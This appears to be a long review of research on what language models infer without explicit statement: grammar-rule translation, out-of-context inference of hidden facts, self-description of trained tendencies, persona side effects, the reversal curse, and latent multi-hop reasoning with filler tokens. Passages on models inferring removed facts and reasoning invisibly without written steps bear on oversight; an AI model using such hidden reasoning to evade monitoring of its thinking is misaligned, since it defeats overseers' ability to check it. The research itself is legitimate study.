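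The model struggles when it has to find the right rule itself. With all 109 rules in the prompt (about 4,000 tokens), Qwen2.5-72B picked out the necessary one only about half the time. The rate rose to 85 to 89 per cent when Zhang and colleagues showed it one rule at a time and asked whether that rule applied. A standard word-matching search program had the right rule among its first five results for only 27 per cent of the Chinese sentences and 42 per cent of the Zhuang ones. The program that chose passages for Šnajdr and colleagues also matched text, so their model may often have been given the wrong passages.

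Complicated rules were harder for models to apply. When the prompt included the necessary rule in prose, scores for translation into Chinese fell from 65.6 for the easiest rules to 34.6 for the hardest, which take about two operations each. Writing the rules as code instead raised the score for the hardest ones to 48.6.

### Formal grammars with no examples

The Zhuang rules still had to do with a real language, and real sentences have more than one good translation. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, replaced the language with a formal system in which every sentence has a single correct answer. Its grammar is a list of paired rules. One of their illustrations is:

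VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

This means that the verb comes before the noun phrase in a verb phrase in the first language, and after it in the second. Other rules pair individual words, such as "open" with the Japanese *akemasu*. Applying the rules to "I open the box" gives *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The experiments used only invented words, such as *rofxew*, so no model could have been trained on them. The prompt contained the grammar and the sentence to translate, but no translated examples.

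In the main experiment the first language put its verbs before the object and the second put them after. Only a perfect translation counted.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% | 4.6% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

Longer sentences also hurt. GPT-5 translated 95 per cent of the shortest ones perfectly, at about five words, and 73 per cent of the longest, at about 36. (The exact figures are shaky, since GPT-5 managed only 21 per cent in a second experiment with a grammar of nearly the same size and the same word orders.)

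Petty and colleagues describe this as a decline with the size of the grammar, which is true by their definition but easy to misread. In the 57-rule grammar that they print in full, 26 rules concern structure and the rest concern words. The sizes of the other grammars match what adding only nouns, verbs, names and adjectives would produce, so apparently only the vocabulary grew. GPT-5's most common mistakes fit this explanation, since they were choosing the wrong word from the second language, leaving a word untranslated and dropping a word. Changing the second language's word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's performance.

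Word order greatly affected the weakest of the three models, GPT-5-nano. With a tiny grammar, it translated 89 per cent of sentences perfectly when both languages had the same word order, but only 12 per cent when the second language put its verbs last. Even then, it found exactly the right set of words 80 per cent of the time. It could use the dictionary part of a grammar but not the part about structure, much like Gemini 1.5 Flash with the Kalamang book.

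### Why the studies disagree

Petty and colleagues found that GPT-5 translated accurately from rules alone, and they present this as a correction to Aycock and colleagues. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results can be right.

Differences between the models are only part of the explanation. GPT-5 appeared more than a year after Gemini 1.5 Flash and is far more capable, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano shows how much capability matters when a rule requires reordering words. But Qwen2.5-72B, which dates from 2024 like Gemini 1.5 Flash, could apply one plain Zhuang rule. A version of Qwen2.5 a tenth of that size could too, though less well.

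The prompt that Aycock and colleagues used also required Gemini to give its translation on the first line and allowed reasoning only afterwards, whereas Petty and colleagues invited their models to write out intermediate steps. This difference may matter because a model can imitate examples in one go, but applying a rule takes several steps, such as identifying the object, finding its marker, attaching it and moving the verb. Some evidence supports this explanation. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, enciphered pieces of Latin and French to make languages that no model had seen, then varied whether the prompt contained excerpts from a grammar, the examples found in those excerpts, or both. According to a summary by Šnajdr and colleagues, models had a measurable ability to learn from the descriptions, and fine-tuning on written chains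 of thought greatly improved that ability, except on complex grammar.

Asking models to reason doesn't seem to be enough, though. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to improve grammar prompts with chain of thought, which made the translations worse. In Šnajdr and colleagues' work, the models reasoned step by step throughout, and the grammar passages still added little.

Models may also struggle to find the right rule in a book with 81,300 tokens of explanation, since Qwen2.5-72B failed half of the time with a list of only 4,000 tokens. If this were the only obstacle, a model given just the relevant passages should do well. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly that with Manchu in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*. They matched 26 features of Manchu grammar to excerpts from grammar books, and a program analysed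 each sentence and selected only the excerpts for the features it contained. The excerpts improved translation slightly, but much less than a dictionary or parallel sentences did, although they did help with some individual sentences. However, the study tested translation out of Manchu, the direction in which a model needs grammar least.

The form of the rules matters somewhat. A formal grammar leaves nothing to interpret, and code leaves little. A reference grammar is a scholarly argument about a language, full of exceptions and cross-references, rather than a set of instructions. Rewriting rules as code raised Qwen2.5-72B's scores by eight to eleven points on Zhuang. On Kalamang, it added less than two points for translation into English and nothing for translation from English into Kalamang.

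For that last comparison, Zhang and colleagues used passages from the Kalamang grammar and the sentences that illustrate them. It gives the best available estimate of how much the book's explanations help when a model has the right one and all the word meanings. Without word meanings, Qwen2.5-72B scored 8.6 chrF++ into Kalamang. The word meanings raised this to 63.8, and adding the relevant passage in prose raised it to 67.3. Into English, the scores were 9.3, 34.6 and 39.2. An irrelevant passage added next to nothing, so the relevant one did help, but much less than for Zhuang. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues chose Zhuang sentences that each depended on a single rule, whereas most of the Kalamang sentences depend on several and the model was given only one.

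## Can a model infer a fact that no training document states?

*Connecting the Dots* tested models on five tasks in which no training document states the answer, unlike a grammar book, which states the rules of its language. In one task, a model identified City 50337 as Paris. Success varied greatly between tasks, and sometimes between nearly identical questions within a task.

### The set-up and the baseline

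In every task, a latent fact *z* generates both the training documents *D* and the test questions *Q*:

*D* ~ *T*(*z*)

*Q* ~ *E*(*z*)

Here ~ means "drawn at random from", and *T* and *E* are two different probability distributions over texts. Apart from general knowledge, only *z* links them.

Some test questions ask for *z* directly, such as which city a code stands for. Others require the model to use *z*. The researchers never trained a model on the direct questions. They trained on the second kind in only one task, about hidden mathematical functions, because it was too hard otherwise. In that task, they trained the model to combine some of the functions, then tested it on combining the rest.

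A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned anything. If City 50337 is Paris, a model that answers "Paris" to every question about a mystery city will be right about it. An untrained model is a weak baseline because it often refuses to answer. For questions without multiple-choice options, the researchers therefore used a baseline with shuffled prompts. They kept the target answer fixed, asked the trained model about other codes as well, and recorded how often it gave that answer. A model that always answers "Paris" scores 100 per cent on City 50337, but its baseline for Paris is also 100 per cent, so it does no better than the baseline. With five hidden cities, the average baseline cannot exceed 20 per cent, because each answer can name only one city and the five baselines therefore add up to at most 100 per cent.

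### Locating five cities

In the Locations task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random five-digit codes. For each hidden city, they chose 500 real cities for comparison, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that a close neighbour could not reveal its location. They spread the 500 across the world by picking a country at random and taking its largest unused city.

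Each comparison produced ten question-and-answer documents, five about distance and five about direction, each worded differently. This gave 5,000 documents per hidden city, and another 45 comparing it with the other four hidden cities and with itself brought the total to 5,045. The distances contained the random errors and rounding described earlier, and about half were in miles.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different codes, and used every document once. The copies learned the training task fairly well, with a typical error of 283 kilometres for distant cities that had not appeared in training. They did worse on cities closer than 2,000 kilometres, probably because their training included no distances that short.

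GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, not counting refusals, when asked which city a code stood for. The baseline scored at most 20 per cent. GPT-3.5 could also pick Paris from a list that included Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. When asked about local food, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57 per cent against four alternatives from nearby countries, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

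The 56 per cent result is for five of the world's best-known cities, and it would probably have been lower for a random sample of towns. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model seems to have combined rough evidence about location with a strong tendency to name famous places, an approach that works when the answer is famous.

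### Coins, functions and parities

The other tasks replaced geography with small problems in probability, arithmetic and logic, mostly written as Python code. The researchers trained several copies of each model on each task:

| Task | What is hidden | Documents | Copies of GPT-3.5 | Copies of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Five cities | 25,225 | 10 | 5 |
| Coins | The biases of four coins | 6,000, each used four times | 24 | 8 |
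| Functions | 19 functions | 96,000 | 10 | None |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five functions are in use | 6,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Parity Learning | The values of eight variables | 32,000 | 10 | 5 |

In Coins, each document reports a single flip of a coin with a name such as KLS. Two of the four coins are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails to the same degree. In the training data for half of the copies of the model, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 per cent of the time, and for the rest, 80 per cent. GPT-3.5 did better than its baseline at identifying which side a coin favoured, and at choosing whether to bet 25 or 75 on it. It could not distinguish biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-4 did this very well.

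The hardest question was whether the bias was 70 or 80 per cent, which takes over a hundred flips to establish with much confidence. Every copy favoured 80, whichever coin it had trained on, but the copies trained on the 80 per cent coin favoured it more strongly. By comparing the strength of these preferences, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of the 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. The weights therefore contained information about which coin a copy had trained on, but a user could not have learned this from the copy's preferred answer alone.

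Each document in the Functions task gives one input and one output for a function with a random name. If the function turns 19 into 6, it might subtract 13, or divide by 3 and round down. A second example, in which it turns 30 into 10, rules out subtracting 13. After training on about 5,000 documents per function, GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with those that both multiply and add. It could also find a possible input for a given output, which it had not been trained to do.

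In this task, GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no ability to define *x* + 5. It often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number but not which one. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes gave the text that Python displays for a function object instead of defining the function. The model combined functions poorly even with the extra training. It beat its baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting two functions' outputs, but by only 6 when feeding one function's output into another.

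In the Parity Learning task, eight variables have hidden values, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each training document gives only whether the sum of four, five or six of them is odd or even. If *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* is even, *A* could still be either 0 or 1, so the model has to combine several documents, as in solving simultaneous equations. When asked directly for a variable's value, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct one an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

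Some documents make this task a little easier because they determine a variable's value by themselves. The same variable can appear twice in a sum and cancel out. For example, *A* + *A* + *B* + *B* + *C* is odd exactly when *C* is 1. About 18 per cent of the possible five-variable sums reduce to a single variable. If the three lengths were equally common, these sums would make up 6 per cent of all the documents, or about 1,900 of the 32,000. The task therefore doesn't strictly require a model to combine documents, although the model still has to account for the cancellation.

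### How the tasks differ from real cases

All five tasks are easier than inferring a fact that someone has removed from an ordinary corpus, because the fine-tuning data contain no irrelevant documents and come in only a few forms. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that real data are messier, but point out that their greater variety could also help a model.

The answers were also already familiar from pretraining. GPT-3.5's pretraining data included a great deal about Paris and many functions like *x* + 14. The researchers repeated the task using less familiar functions with larger constants, and GPT-3.5 could still define *x* + 883, so it was probably not just recalling examples from pretraining. But adding a number is a familiar idea even when the number is unusual. None of the tasks required the model to form a new concept, as reconstructing an unknown scientific result might.

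Treutlein, Choi and colleagues posted about the work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where a critic raised a related objection. The critic argued that training merely attaches the function's name to an idea the model already has, and that calling this "reasoning" is dubious. The reply was that models learned to predict their training data much more reliably than they learned to answer questions about the hidden fact. If they only needed to attach the name, a model that had learned to predict its training data should be able to answer the questions too.

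In four of the tasks, the hidden fact has a name. "City 50337" appears in thousands of documents and again in the test question, so the model can attach everything it learns to that one label. A deleted fact about a pathogen would have no such label. Mixture of Functions tests what happens without one. There are five functions, such as 3*x* and *x* − 1, and each copy of the model is trained on two of them. Each document gives three input-output pairs from one of the two functions, without naming it. A single document is therefore enough to identify one function, but the hidden fact is which two functions the whole dataset uses.

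GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers listed all five functions and asked it to pick the two it might have encountered, it did poorly, though better than its baseline. It also did better than the untrained model at stating how many functions there were. To help the model, the researchers put a training prompt with its outputs blanked out before each question, so that the familiar format could stand in for a name. Mixture of Functions is the closest of the five tasks to a realistic case, and the poor performance on it is the best reason not to generalise from the Paris result.

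### Older models, larger models and newer ones

GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from making better use of what it had learned rather than from learning the data more thoroughly. The researchers had also tuned their settings on GPT-3.5, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

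Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when OpenAI hasn't disclosed how their architectures and fine-tuning methods differ. There were also exceptions. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating a coin's exact bias. When the researchers ran Parity Learning on Meta's Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter version answered direct questions about the variables better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

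Treutlein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability would probably improve as models got larger. They thought it unlikely that the models of the time could make dangerous inferences of this kind, because the test problems were simple and the results brittle. They also said that basically every task they tried had worked, but only after they adjusted the difficulty. The difficulty of the five tasks was therefore set to suit the models, though the tasks were not rare successes picked from many failures.

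Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran versions of Locations and Functions on OLMo 3, an open model from late 2025. Its developers released many checkpoints (copies saved at different points during pretraining). The researchers fine-tuned these on the hidden cities and functions, then asked what the labels stood for. Success rose and fell abruptly from one checkpoint to another instead of improving steadily, even though scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

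This result shows that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's older models, but OLMo 3 is much less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so we can't tell from it how strong the effect has become. If the ability comes and goes during pretraining, a difference between a small and a large released model may also be partly due to when each one's training stopped, not only to size. Still, Wen and colleagues found that larger models generalised more often across their full set of tests, which also covers other kinds of generalisation.

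### Acting on a fact and stating it

A model that behaves in line with a fact, such as by giving accurate distances to City 50337, may still be unable to state the fact by answering "Paris". In Mixture of Functions, models made near-perfect predictions but answered poorly when asked which functions were in use. For the named functions, one of the researchers later compared how accurately each trained copy computed a function on unfamiliar inputs with how often it could define that function. The correlation was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

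In Coins, models trained on a coin with an 80 per cent bias came to predict the favoured side more than 90 per cent of the time. It is therefore unclear whether a correct answer should state the bias in the data or the bias the model learned. The researchers rescored the answers against the learned biases, but the results were inconclusive, as scores on the free-form question fell for GPT-3.5 and rose for GPT-4.

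Jan Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that models can state facts about their own behaviour. In one experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, then asked them how they chose between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), other models that had been writing insecure code could state that their code was insecure. These experiments have the same structure as the earlier tasks, with individual choices as the documents, the tendency as *z*, and "you" in place of "City 50337".

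The risk result doesn't clearly require models to draw on privileged access to their own internal workings, though *Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that it does. GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin was biased after training on its flips, which isn't introspection, and a model might learn that its own choices lean towards risk in much the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also describes a study by Plunkett and others, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report those weights accurately without observing their own choices. This is harder to explain as a lucky guess, because common sense would not supply random weights.

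Later studies found limits to models' self-description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reliably produced accurate self-description with a very small change to a model's weights, but the ability was not universal and stayed within the area that the training covered. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined models trained to predict their own tendency to agree. The models became far better at predicting it, but the training also changed the tendency. The change was greatest in a Llama model, whose self-description partly matched its behavior before training, which shows that training a model to describe itself can make the description out of date.

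### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

Abduction infers the most likely explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained, whereas induction infers a general fact from examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could perform abduction using facts from its training. They used descriptions of three chatbots, some invented and some borrowed from earlier work. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, without any examples of it talking.

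They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the behaviour of one of the chatbots, and asked for its name and how it behaved. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent with no earlier replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it *less* likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. One success in six is weak evidence of a general ability, and German is a much more obvious clue than a preference for vowels.

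The facts here are less hidden than in Locations. The training documents state outright that Pangolin speaks German, and the prompt contains the German replies, so the model only has to connect the two.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues also moved the examples of behaviour into training. They fine-tuned models in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. GPT-4o reached 50 per cent after four rounds if it had first trained on the chatbot descriptions, and after seven if it had not, so the descriptions evidently made the behaviour easier to learn. The model called itself Axolotl most often after about two rounds, then less and less, apart from a brief rise at the fifth. By the sixth, it did so less often than before the first round, although its replies were more like Axolotl's than ever. Its statements about which chatbot it was therefore became a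 worse guide to its behaviour as the behaviour grew stronger. The model may have stopped using the name through ordinary forgetting, since later training can overwrite earlier facts.

### Personas and eras

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can change a model's apparent identity. They fine-tuned models on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together pointed to a particular person, and the models took on that person's character. Models trained to give outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century.

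These results resemble City 50337, because the model infers something that would explain many small examples. But the City 50337 researchers generated their documents with Paris as the hidden city, so there was a right answer to find. The bird names have no single right answer, because they would fit both a Victorian speaker and a modern assistant working from an old book. Nothing in the data makes the Victorian explanation correct, and it is false as a belief about the present date. The bird-name experiment shows that models generalise to a broad explanation of their training data, but not that they can be relied on to find the true one.

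Wen and colleagues tested a related ability, this time with the evidence in the prompt, which contained between 90 and 102 biographical facts about a historical figure. One of the six figures was Adolf Hitler, and the facts about him included his dog's name. From fairly early in pretraining, the larger OLMo 3 model identified him about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. A model that reliably names the person may still be unable to use that identification to recall other facts.

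It is unclear whether anyone can predict such changes from the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to collect 6,575 datasets that produce unexpected behaviour, such as adopting a nineteenth-century persona. In 63 per cent of trials, machine learning researchers who examined a sample of 64 datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a leading language model scored 86 per cent. The search favoured datasets with effects that are hard to foresee, so people would probably do better on ordinary training data. Many of the side effects also don't depend on a hidden fact, so the collection is better evidence about changes in behaviour than about inference.

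*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found more regularity in how far a change spreads. Training a model to show a trait, such as giving unsafe advice, in one domain can make the trait appear in another. For each pair of domains, the relationship between how much a model learned in the first and how much spread to the second was about the same across model families and sizes. But someone has to measure a pair of domains to know its relationship, so the finding doesn't help much with a side effect nobody has thought to look for.

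### From sports teams to politics

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tried to predict a side effect of fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, to name a favourite sports team. One learned from 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and the other from 99 examples with teams from the South. If the models inferred a typical supporter from each region, the coastal one should have become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Terry had registered nine questions beforehand, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, which the models answered with a number from 0 to 9.

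Both fine-tuned models' answers changed substantially, but mostly in the same way, and neither model became clearly liberal or conservative. For example, both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned models occasionally rated theirs at 1.

The shared change probably has little to do with regions. The original model tends to say it has no views before giving them, and training on either dataset taught it to state a preference directly. Terry suggests this explanation, but also that the training may have made the models less coherent. The test also gave the models limited opportunity to make regional inferences, because it used about a hundred examples of a single question and a team's location is only a loose clue to its supporters' politics.

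When Terry asked the models to explain their most extreme ratings, some answers defended the ratings and others were nonsense. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1, the Southern model sometimes answered that it did not support gay marriage, sometimes that marriage equality was a basic human right, and sometimes that it should have given a 9.

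## Can a model combine separately learned facts without writing out steps?

A model that has inferred that City 50337 is Paris must still combine that fact with another to say what people eat there. Two-hop questions test this step alone. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model has to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

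A model that must answer immediately has to retrieve both facts in a single forward pass, which runs through its layers in a fixed order. One layer has to identify Lennon before a later layer can retrieve Ono. If the model stores the fact about the song in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage in layer 10, it identifies Lennon too late to use the fact about the marriage.

Experiments on real facts support this account. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes how Eden Biran and colleagues found that a model identifies the bridge entity in early layers and retrieves the second fact in later ones. Biran's team then copied the model's internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave it another chance to retrieve the second fact. This corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, so in many cases the model had apparently stored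 both facts but had too few layers left to retrieve the second.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models often couldn't reverse even a single fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 on invented facts about celebrities, then asked the models about those facts in the opposite order. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no pair could match anything from pretraining. Some facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always appeared with the description first.

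Models trained on a fact stated in one order failed to recall it in the other. For example, after training on sentences that named Barrington before the film, a model asked who directed the film was no more likely to produce Barrington's name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found the same failure across model sizes and families, and augmenting the training data didn't help.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child in those pairs, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Part of the gap could come from training that discourages GPT-4 from discussing private individuals, but Llama 1 models without such training were also much better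 at naming the parent than the child.

Later work traced the problem to the order of words in the training text. Models learn to predict the next word, so a sentence that begins with Barrington trains them to continue from her name to her film, but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in both directions. The models could identify well enough that one relation was the inverse of another. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposes adding reversed text to the training data, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a different training objective raised Llama's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

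The curse therefore matters most for facts that appear in only one order in the training data. Most common facts probably appear in both orders in web text, which may be why nobody noticed the problem earlier.

In the Functions task, GPT-3.5 could work back from a function's output to a possible input without any training in that direction. This seems to contradict all of the above, but the difference probably lies in what the model has to recall. To name the director of an invented film, it must produce an arbitrary name that it has never had to produce when given the film. A question about a function includes the function's name, and if the model can recall a rule such as "subtract 13" from that name, it can find the input with ordinary arithmetic. Describing the rule and asking for the function's random name would be a closer match to the celebrity test.

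### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues wanted a two-hop test that models could not answer from memory. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and wrote 30 versions of each question and answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on all the individual facts, always in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

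The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also check the probability given to the correct city, which was about the same as for a randomly chosen answer.

The order in which the layers store the facts does not explain this failure. If training had placed the facts in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. To check, the researchers trained Llama's early layers only on the marriages and its later layers only on the birthplaces, but accuracy without written steps stayed near chance. They also added a training signal that pushed the model's internal state towards the bridge entity. The model learned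 to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

Llama did answer some questions without writing out steps when both facts had always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten irrelevant pairs. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document teaches the model a direct link from Russ to Showing, because the city regularly appears soon after his name. If so, the model answers by recalling that link rather than by combining the two facts. The same effect could inflate results on real facts, since people tend to write about connected facts in the same place.

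The clearest success came from joining a new fact to a familiar one. Llama learned, for instance, that Scala is the favourite programming language of an invented woman called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The researchers then asked who created her favourite language, or when that language came out. Across 17 sets of about 20 such facts, Llama recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the familiar ones about 65 per cent of the time. It correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out steps.

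No document could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, so this is strong evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts in a forward pass. The result is modest, though, because Llama succeeded in less than a third of the cases where it had presumably learned both facts.

### Two and three hops over real facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that link unrelated real facts through numbers, to make memorized answers unlikely. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question required adding iodine's atomic number to 1900, then giving the day of the month on which that year's physics Nobel laureate was born.

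Greenblatt tested models with and without filler tokens, which contain no information about the answer. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. One suggested reason is that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much to use.

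Repeating the question worked about as well as adding filler. A related test asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When the prompt contained no worked examples, five repetitions of the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7 to 84.7 per cent.

Several checks make memorization and guessing unlikely explanations for the correct answers. Greenblatt chose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. He left out phrases that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may link them directly to Andrew Johnson. He also confirmed that Opus 4.5 knew 99.7 per cent of the individual facts, so ignorance of them can't explain its errors.

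The Gemini scores are less certain than the others. Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly less than 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52 per cent instead of 31, while Gemini scored 53 instead of 60.

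### Why meaningless tokens help

A count to 300 in the prompt can help a model name an element because the model processes every token in its prompt and can use the positions of these filler tokens to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models processed the filler tokens. When the task was to add two retrieved numbers, one number was most readable at the early filler tokens and the other further along, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When a model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

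Brauer and colleagues also copied the model's stored state at the filler tokens from one question to a second. This made the first question's answer much more likely, so the model was using what it had stored there. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler tokens to work on the question.

Unlike a written chain of thought, filler doesn't lengthen the series of dependent steps a model can complete before it answers, because it adds positions but no layers. In the cases Brauer and colleagues examined, the hidden computation looked less like a written derivation than like an ordinary forward pass spread over extra tokens.

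### GPT-6 Astra

Greenblatt's four-hop result is already out of date. In informal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to answer without writing any reasoning. One question was about the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The models had to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Harder versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description.

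| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These percentages come from asking each question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how reliably Astra answers that one question, not how well it answers questions of that length in general. The 20 per cent is also weak evidence, because most surnames have between four and ten letters and a guess would often be right. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, and much better on many of them.

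OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence. Another possible cause is its design, which reportedly passes text through some layers more than once. This would give the model a second chance to retrieve a fact, much as Biran and colleagues did by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one.

### Why real facts are easier to join

Gemini 3 Pro can chain two unrelated real facts more than half of the time, whereas GPT-4o couldn't chain two invented ones at all. Gemini is the stronger model, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3 8B is much weaker than GPT-4o and still combined some of the facts about Scala.

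The bridge entity is familiar in all the successful cases. In Greenblatt's questions, it is a number, a year, an American state or a famous person. Pretraining data contains many sentences that end with these and many that begin with them, so a model is trained both to produce them as answers and to recall facts about them. Hay, the invented spouse, appeared only in a few dozen paraphrases. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learned one representation of Hay for giving her name as an answer and another for looking up her birthplace, and that the two didn't match.

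Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models recalled nearly all of the individual facts, but almost never answered correctly when asked when a person's friend was born. The researchers then added pretraining text that combined two facts, but for only some of the people. Accuracy on questions that required combining two facts rose as high as 76 per cent for those people and stayed at about 1 per cent for everyone else.

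Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see an individual in combined contexts during pretraining before it can combine facts about that individual without writing out steps. This requirement is too strict for larger models, since Llama did so for Hassan-Virtanen, who appeared in no pretraining text. The extra text may also have taught the small models many of the answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

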